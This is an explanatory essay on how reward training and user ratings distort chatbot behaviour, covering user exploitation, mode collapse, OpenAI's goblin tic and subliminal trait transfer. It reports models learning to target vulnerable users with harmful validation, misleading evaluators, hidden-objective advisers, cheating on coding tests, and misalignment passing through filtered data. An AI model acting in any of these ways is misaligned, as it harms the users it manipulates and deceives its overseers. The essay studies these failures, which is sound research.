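Therapy and advice involve similar requests, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find out why the results differed. They first told the chatbot that it was a therapist, which alone removed the tendency of larger models to do more harm. They then added notes describing exploitable users as vulnerable and easily influenced. This moved the correlation slightly towards the therapy result, though results varied a lot between runs. Finally, they gave both groups of users the same message style, so that only the notes distinguished them, and the correlation came close to the one for therapy.

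Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to explicit warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note about vulnerability, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. The results fit this account, but each change was added to the previous ones. Because the effect of one change may depend on another, the experiment doesn't show what the notes or the uniform style would have done while the chatbot was still a general assistant.

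To separate the effect of size from that of post-training, Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models of about 7 billion parameters in the therapy setting. Both developed large gaps, comparable to those of the smallest chat models, so size alone did not protect them. Chat models of the same size showed little or no targeting. The researchers credit safety training for this difference, but chat models and base models also differ in other ways, and the comparison covers only two base models and one setting.

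Safety training can protect a model here by making harmful answers rare, because reinforcement learning only rewards answers that the model writes. Across 600 messages, half from exploitable users, the model writes 1,500 answers to those users. If a harmful answer had a probability of 1 in 10,000 throughout, it would have a 14% chance of appearing at all. The formula for ideal training leaves out this limit and multiplies the answer's odds however rare it is. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the loop used by Williams and colleagues gives rare answers a better chance, because a single harmful answer can enter training if it ranks among the best of 160. This may be why larger models looked less safe in the earlier study.

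### Could a developer have predicted the outcome?

Tests before training would have been a poor guide to the later gaps. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero in therapy. The 4-billion model's gap stayed at zero for the first half of training, then rose sharply and overtook those of the two smallest models.

Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven existing safety measures predicted the gap, including tests of bias, sycophancy and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Only sycophancy was a strong predictor, and only in the advice setting, where less sycophantic models developed smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.87). The sycophancy correlations in politics (−0.57) and therapy (+0.31) were not statistically significant, and the one in politics depended heavily on individual models. Results on a discrimination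 test correlated significantly with the gap in both therapy (−0.64) and politics (+0.65), but in opposite directions.

Even the result for advice may reflect capability rather than sycophancy. Capability predicted the gap there slightly better, with a correlation of +0.90. Both correlations could be that strong only if the more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic, and 11 models are too few to separate the two explanations.

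### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

The main objection to both studies is that language models played the users and judged the results. Some of the situations are also contrived. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try smoking don't reliably rate the chatbot higher afterwards. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such harm can arise, not how often it does, and that a few users who rate this way would be enough. This reply is convincing for therapy, where they tested small minorities of exploitable users, but weaker for the other settings, where they assumed that every user was exploitable.

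Eshuijs and two colleagues checked GPT-4.1-mini's harm scores by scoring 150 answers themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). It rated the therapy and advice answers as less harmful than they did, so it probably did not exaggerate the problem. The simulated user ratings are less reliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the same users, its ratings came within one point of the original ratings only about 12% of the time. The harm scores are therefore meaningful, but the ratings that produced the harm may not resemble those of any real group of people.

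### Evidence from real ratings

Meta has trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a Love reaction (a heart). They added this reward to existing ones for helpfulness and safety, trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each giving the new reward a different weight, and tested them on the public.

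| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often reacted with hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the model learned to end conversations, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on the reactions. The reward model had learned to give justified refusals lower scores, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

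Real users gave a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, and these were concentrated in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After training, reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A small and unusual part of the traffic can therefore shape a model that everyone uses. The experiment confirms that real feedback can distort a chatbot's behaviour, but Han and colleagues did not report separate results for vulnerable users, so it does not show that such feedback leads a chatbot to target them.

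Ratings of Anthropic's Claude are evidence of what users approve of in riskier conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several simultaneous crises, in about 1 in 300. That is a sixth of the 2% in the simulation, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward harmful answers.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked for answers that could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often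 because these users said they regretted it. Thumbs ratings can therefore penalise harmful answers, but may reward them when users don't notice the harm.

Because this study is observational, it cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts designed to provoke such behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common the behaviour was. Adding other goals to the reward may therefore cancel the incentive that user approval creates for the behaviour without actively discouraging it.

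Other experiments with people support parts of the mechanism. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators a few minutes to check each answer. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming, although the models had not improved at either task. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

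In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited, users preferred validating answers more strongly in conversations where they seemed closed to disagreement. Eshuijs and colleagues built a similar but much more extreme difference between groups into their political setting.

None of these studies trained a model on real ratings and then compared how it treated vulnerable users and other users. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from companion apps that were among the few publicly known to train on user feedback. That training may have contributed, but such apps also attract unusual users and differ from other chatbots in many other ways.

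Asking for ratings later might remove some of the incentive to exploit users. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators gave feedback only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if they followed the chatbot's advice. In simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, models trained this way served users' interests significantly better than those trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on predicting the consequences correctly, which is harder for decisions about addictions or relationships than for purchases.

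## Raters who prefer familiar text, and answers that grow alike

Like a few exploitable users, a weak preference that most raters share can distort a chatbot's behaviour, even if no single answer it produces is bad. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet 100 times to name a US state, and it answered "California" 95 times. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives its most common answer nearly every time, although many others would be just as good.

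Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) attribute the growing similarity of answers to what they call typicality bias. Raters slightly favour text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, and training on their preferences amplifies this into a large effect.

### How strongly raters prefer familiar text

Psychologists have long known that people like things they have met before and tend to believe statements that are easy to read. To look for these tendencies in ratings of chatbots, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They calculated each answer's average log probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM-4.5, then estimated how well the difference within each pair predicted which answer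 raters found more helpful.

The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher score, or about a 59% chance if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave a lower α, between 0.46 and 0.49.

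However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. The more typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, in which case raters were right to prefer it and α partly measures quality.

*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a cruder check on four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence about human taste because the check did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 rather than people chose the preferred answers.

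### How a 60/40 split becomes 92/8

The ideal result of reward training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β). Suppose the reward consists of the answer's true usefulness, u, plus a bonus for typicality:

reward(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log old(y | x).

The bonus contributes a factor of exp(α log old/β), which is the same as old raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the starting probability gives

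new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( u(x, y)/β ).

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for both, and

new odds = (old odds)^(1 + α/β).

If the base model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, the odds between them are 1.5 to 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, training raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β = 6, making them 11.4 to 1, or about 92% to 8%.

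| Commoner answer's share before training | After training, α/β = 1 | After training, α/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59.9% | 76.9% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 91.9% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

Data skew sets the starting split. A 60/40 split stays at 60/40 with unbiased raters, and a 50/50 split stays at 50/50 with biased raters, but a 60/40 split with biased raters becomes 92/8. Skew and bias interact on the log-odds scale as well as in percentages, because the bias multiplies the starting log-odds by 6 instead of adding a fixed amount. The interaction contrast is about 2.0 in log-odds.

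The less common a view is at the start, the greater the proportion of its share it loses. If three equally defensible views start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the same training leaves them at about 95%, 4.4% and 0.4%. A less common answer can still win if it is more useful, but it needs a larger advantage than it would if raters were unbiased. In the 60/40 example, the answer at 40% would need a usefulness score 0.24 higher to become as common as the other, compared with 0.04 under unbiased raters.

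Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over all tokens. The two are the same for a one-token answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 in the formula, and with β at 0.1 a 60/40 split would become about 61/39. The derivation therefore explains a model that always says "California" much better than it explains one whose long stories all resemble each other. Even the "California" explanation holds only if the bias that raters showed on HelpSteer carries over to one-word answers.

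### How much variety models have lost

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another company's chatbot may not bring much variety.

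These scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to zero. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs still score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But nobody collected human answers for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the similarity is abnormal.

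Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some answers dominate. They asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Of the 12 subjects they tried, time produced some of the least varied answers.

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions avoids the need for a human baseline. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models on 15 tasks, measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Their wording often became more varied while their content converged, so a test that counts repeated phrases could have missed the change.

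### When narrowing does harm

Losing variety is sometimes harmless. On a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the decline in variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured was among correct programs, and the rest came from the disappearance of wrong ones. In creative writing, variety fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct kinds of story to about 2.6, yet a model acting as judge preferred the less varied stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A user who wants one good story is better off. The harm appears only when many people ask for a story and get much the same one.

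Narrowing does more damage when the variety of answers is what researchers want to measure. Some researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question and treat the reply as one draw from the opinions such people hold. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this on GPT-4o with questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They repeated some combinations of person and question 50 times each, and for 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. Across 100 questions, an average of 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Copying the demographic details of actual respondents into the prompts did not help.

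A researcher who relied on these replies would see far less disagreement than exists and could miss minority positions. The same may happen to people who ask a chatbot about contested questions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, one of the two post-trained OLMo 3 models gave answers that were 78% less varied than the base model's. The other model's answers also contradicted one another less often than the base model's did, which suggests that its positions had converged along with its wording.

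Ordinary evaluations are poor at detecting that answers have grown alike, because they score answers one at a time. Every answer can be accurate, polite and popular with raters while the whole set leaves out most of what people think. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend asking the same question many times and evaluating the distribution of the answers.

### Does the loss come from preference training?

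OLMo 3 lost most of the variety in its answers before developers trained it on preferences. If typicality bias were the main cause, most of the loss should have come during that training. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| OLMo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
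| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues connect the size of each loss of variety to the training data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, whereas Instruct's examples came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct began from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when its developers retrained it. Something like typicality bias could have contributed to the 23-point loss in Instruct's preference stage, but the taste of human raters cannot have been the direct cause, because other models supplied the preference pairs and judgements.

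Two other studies find losses before preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training and measured how predictable their short stories were to an unrelated model. Supervised fine-tuning made the stories 9.2% less surprising per token in one family and 24.9% in the other, and preference training did not reduce surprise further. Jang and colleagues found that a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning was much worse than its base model at producing varied answers on request. OLMo-2, though, got worse at this at every stage, including preference training.

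The training method may also contribute to answers growing alike. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replacing the standard loss function and keeping the same training examples preserved noticeably more variety in creative writing.

Other researchers blame the algorithm used in reinforcement learning. Under the ideal formula, the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, but *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that this ratio changes in a simplified version of real training. Because the algorithm rewards only answers that the model writes, it reinforces the more common of two correct answers more often, which makes that answer even more common. Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, any correct answer that starts out more likely than the other correct ones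 eventually takes all the probability, even though its reward is no higher.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards similar answers, and that the penalty only opposes it. A weak penalty may not be enough. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the penalty is weak, a model that cannot represent the ideal mixture of correct answers tends to settle on a narrow set of reliable ones.

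The algorithmic explanation requires skewed data but not biased raters. Like typicality bias, it predicts that an answer with a small lead becomes nearly the only one. The evidence from OLMo 3 is mixed. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model much. On school mathematics, however, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, probably because the model concentrated on one way of solving each problem.

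The bias in HelpSteer is real, and the derivation is sound for the reward it assumes, but how much of the narrowing in actual models comes from raters is unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not retrain a model on preference data with the bias removed. A direct test would train one model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs whose two answers are equally likely under the base model, then compare how varied the two models' answers are.

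Many developers now use models as raters, which could make the bias stronger if training also made those models prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. When they asked trained judges which of two stories was better, the estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point for every judge, though the data could not rule out a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most. However, when asked which text was more creative, one judge chose a scrambled version of a story's words over the story itself 87% of the time.

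### Collapse is not inevitable

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute the idea that language models inevitably lack variety. They divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started much closer to 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the solutions, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied.

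Further supervised fine-tuning on answers from real people corrected the errors in both directions. After about 3,000 survey answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. Training on fewer answers could make the ratio worse. For the model that had started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching rates cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human distribution and the model's. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore also reproduce the variety in their answers.

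This is good evidence against inevitability, but it does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' account, because the experiments did not include preference training. It also fits the OLMo 3 results. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to cover every kind of answer in its examples, whereas reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on one. Covering examples from thousands of people requires much more variety than covering examples from two other models.

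### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, which gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name, changes only the prompt. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A collapsed model still gives its most likely reply, which for this request is a list of different jokes. With this method, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 5 times in 100 instead of 95, and the number of states it mentioned rose from 2 to 20. In creative writing, variety rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

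Most of the benefit comes from asking for a list. On 40 questions with many correct answers, models covered 10% of those answers when the researchers asked for one at a time, 64% when they asked for a plain list, and 67% when they also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or somewhat worse.

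For surveys, the probabilities are useful in themselves. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate how the public would answer each question, instead of simulating respondents, the average error fell from 46% to 22%. The model evidently retained information about the range of opinion that was missing from its individual answers. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fully solve the problem, but the change they tested, switching off the Think model's reasoning, is very different from asking for a list.

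Prompting a model for several answers at once makes replies longer and more expensive, and smaller models sometimes write worse when they do this. It also helps only people who know to ask, so Jiang and colleagues want developers to preserve variety during training as well.

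## How a taste for goblins spread through OpenAI's models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. The habit was nearly harmless, and some users found it charming. The case matters because OpenAI traced the cause. OpenAI had only listed possible causes for the flattery that followed its April 2025 update, but its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) identifies one reward signal and gives evidence that its effect spread to conversations where the signal had never been applied.

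### From a word count to a reward

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

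Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they came from. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT was Nerdy, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response used the word about 78 times as often as any other response.

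This concentration could have causes other than training. The prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

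Comparing answers to the same task rules out the subject of the conversation as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or a playful style in which goblins are common. Scoring the same answer with and without the mention of a goblin would distinguish the two. Either reward would make answers that mention creatures more likely, but the difference matters for the fix because a reward for playfulness could promote another tic once the goblins are gone. OpenAI did find other tic words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

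An audit of this kind is easy when a word search can find the behaviour. To trace flattery the same way, a developer would first need a reliable grader to pick out the flattering answers.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

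The formula for ideal training does not predict this spread. It treats each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only to Nerdy prompts would leave answers to all other prompts unchanged. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others.

*Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training agents, analyses a minimal version of the problem with two contexts and two actions. Part of the model's preference depends on the context, and part is a shared bias that shifts the log-odds equally in both. If one action is correct too often during training, the model can get more reward by favouring it in both contexts, and the shared bias grows. The goblin figures fit this pattern, because for a rare word, equal relative rises in frequency are almost exactly equal rises in log-odds. OpenAI also does not mention any reward that penalised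 goblins in ordinary conversations.

A chart of plain rates can hide this kind of spread. Suppose Nerdy responses start with 7.8 goblins per 1,000 and other responses with 0.1, matching the 78-fold difference, and training triples both rates. The Nerdy rate rises by 15.6 and the other by only 0.2, which would look flat on the chart. But other responses outnumber Nerdy ones by 39 to 1, so they would still contribute a third of the new goblins.

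OpenAI measured how the Nerdy reward favoured goblins and found that both rates rose in parallel. It is a good inference that the reward caused the rise, but some other change in the same training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI reports no training run without the reward.

### The loop through reused answers

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have carried the habit further:

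1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the tic more likely still.

The fourth step matters most for the spread. Once goblins appear in fine-tuning examples, any model trained on those examples can pick up the habit without the Nerdy reward, even if it never had a Nerdy personality.

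The fifth step is less certain because OpenAI does not say how it chose the answers it reused. A model that perfectly imitates a dataset in which 1% of answers mention goblins will mention them in 1% of its own. The habit grows only if the selection of answers for the dataset favours those that mention goblins. If each round of selection doubled their odds, five rounds would raise the rate from 1% to about 24%.

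Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested such loops in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small and medium-sized open models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or sycophancy, and then trained each new generation on its predecessor's answers. With supervised fine-tuning, which restarted from the original model each time, the trait usually persisted or faded. Given enough examples, it could last for 20 generations without growing. The trait did grow in a few runs, but when the researchers repeated one of them ten times with new random seeds for the later generations, none of the repeats reproduced the growth.

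Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues trained each generation to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's, starting from the predecessor's weights. Traits then grew reliably across a wide range of settings, but restarting from the original model each time almost always prevented this. Although the datasets were small by commercial standards, the results suggest that reusing answers mostly preserves a habit, and that amplifying it requires a continuing reward or preference.

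### Why GPT-5.5 inherited the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4's reasoning version fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet OpenAI recorded another increase in goblin mentions over GPT-5.4. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

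Those examples are a plausible cause, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much they contributed or say whether the faulty reward was still active during part of GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning. If it was, the model could have learned the habit afresh as well as inheriting it. The results of Roe and colleagues give some reason to suspect this, since copying alone would explain continued mentions of goblins more easily than an increase in them. Training GPT-5.5 again without the creature examples would measure their contribution, but it would be very expensive for such a minor question.

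As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Willison (2026) published the instruction the day before OpenAI's explanation appeared. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had meanwhile asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the result looked much more like a goblin.

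A quick test could easily have missed the habit. The forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes spending about an hour trying to get OpenAI's models to mention goblins in simple one-message chats. Every attempt failed, although traffic from LM Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, had shown the trend. If goblins appeared in one answer per 1,000, a tester trying 100 prompts would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

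### One faulty reward, or several causes?

A fair objection is that a single bad reward caused this episode. OpenAI writes that "many small incentives" shape a model's behaviour, but it identifies only one that favoured goblins. If removing that reward would have prevented the episode, properly testing it by itself would have been enough to catch the problem.

The objection is right about where the habit began, but the other stages affected how far it spread and how long it lasted. If the effect had stayed with the Nerdy prompt, it would have reached 2.5% of responses and ended in March. This is carry-over, one of the four routes to joint harm, and it doesn't require a second pressure in favour of goblins.

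Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on this case in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, and their results suggest that earlier training can matter a great deal. They fine-tuned small models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. In some runs, they trained only under a persona prompt, such as one describing a competitive individual. In others, they first trained the model on goblin answers with no system prompt. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over several persona prompts.

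| Goblin training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

By itself, training under a persona prompt barely affected other conversations, where the share of answers mentioning goblins rose to only 0.4%. After the earlier training, it raised that share by 21.6 percentage points, from 46.4% to 68.0%. The interaction is strong in percentage points but may not be in log-odds. The larger rise multiplied the odds of a goblin mention by about 2.5. The smaller one did the same if the untrained model mentioned goblins in about 0.16% of answers, and multiplied the odds by more if it mentioned them less often, which seems likely.

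The evidence for an interaction is better where the two training stages taught different behaviours. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to be sycophantic under a persona prompt, its sycophancy rate was 20.7 points higher under that prompt than elsewhere. When they trained the model to mention goblins first, the gap was only 7.4 points. Goblin training doesn't teach sycophancy, so it apparently changed how far the sycophancy spread beyond the persona prompt. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. On their account, the effects of training that changes the default spread widely, while the effects of training under a very different persona tend to stay with that persona. Consistent with this, behaviours across 120 fine-tuned models stayed more confined when the training prompt was further from the default, with correlations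 of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

This theory does not fully explain why goblins spread through OpenAI's models. When Zhao and colleagues used the opening line of the real Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions were mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 points between it and the others. This may be because their goblin runs used supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. In their one reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding tests under a programmer's prompt, and then cheated in 53.6% of answers even under a prompt that told it not to. But a programmer's prompt may be closer to the default than a nerdy mentor's, which could also explain why the cheating spread. Another possibility is that OpenAI's goblins spread because ordinary fine-tuning data already contained some.

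The Nerdy prompt also confined more harmful behaviours less well than goblins. The gap was 26.0 points for sycophancy and 18.5 for cheating on code. Zhao and colleagues reduced such leaks by penalising changes to the model's answers when there is no system prompt. In one model trained to mention goblins under a generic assistant prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without reducing them under the training prompt.

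### Is filtering out the words enough?

Filtering removes the visible goblins from reused answers, but a model's preferences can also pass through text that never mentions those preferences. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Misalignment also passed on. When a model was trained on filtered, correct mathematical reasoning from a misaligned model, about 8% of its answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with under 1% for controls.

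The effect appeared only when the two models had the same base model or closely matched ones. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether this was true of its successive models. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) similarly found that both the prompt and the model used to write synthetic training data affect which traits a student model picks up, though it tested only supervised fine-tuning.

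Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that hidden transfer is reliable. In the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model fixed. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually also when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. In one case, a model answered with wolves 50.4% of the time when the prompts matched and 12.9% when the test prompt was blank, close to its original 8.9%. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply there.

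A reward can pass on a hidden preference even if developers reuse no text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student's preference shifted measurably towards that animal in 17 of the 46 valid combinations of model, judge, text and animals. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's choice of animal did not change. However, when the judges had undesirable preferences, such as for rude or harsh answers, some of those preferences did reach the student's answers.

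## Harmless training examples that together suggest a harmful character

A filter that checks training examples one at a time can miss a meaning that is clear only when many are read together. Owain Evans, director of the research group Truthful AI, described an extreme case in a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He and his colleagues had published the experiment in December 2025 in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned a chatbot on 90 innocuous answers about one person's tastes and life. Each answer would fit many people, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler, whom the data never named. The retrained model said its name was Adolf Hitler and correctly named his mother. It also expressed his political aims, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data.

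The missing information came from pretraining, where the model had learned a great deal about Hitler. The researchers got similar results with US presidents, including obscure early ones. In one variation, about 70 facts were enough, and Evans guessed that fewer would do. He described the results without giving rates. He also called the setup contrived and said it was unclear whether anything like it would happen by accident.

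A milder version did happen by accident when the team trained models to answer questions with 19th-century bird names that are no longer used. Some of the models then answered other questions as if they were living in that century, citing the electric telegraph as a recent invention and sometimes expressing 19th-century views about women. Other models did not, and the team does not yet know why.

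### How weak clues add up

Fine-tuning behaves somewhat like a search for the character most likely to have given the answers in the data. Each answer multiplies the odds of a character, relative to an ordinary assistant, by the probability that the character would give that answer divided by the probability that the assistant would. If a harmful character starts at odds of 1 to 10 billion and is twice as likely as the assistant to give each answer, it becomes the more likely of the two after 34 answers.

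| Answers in the data | Probability of the harmful character |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001% |
| 20 | 0.01% |
| 30 | 9.7% |
| 35 | 77.5% |
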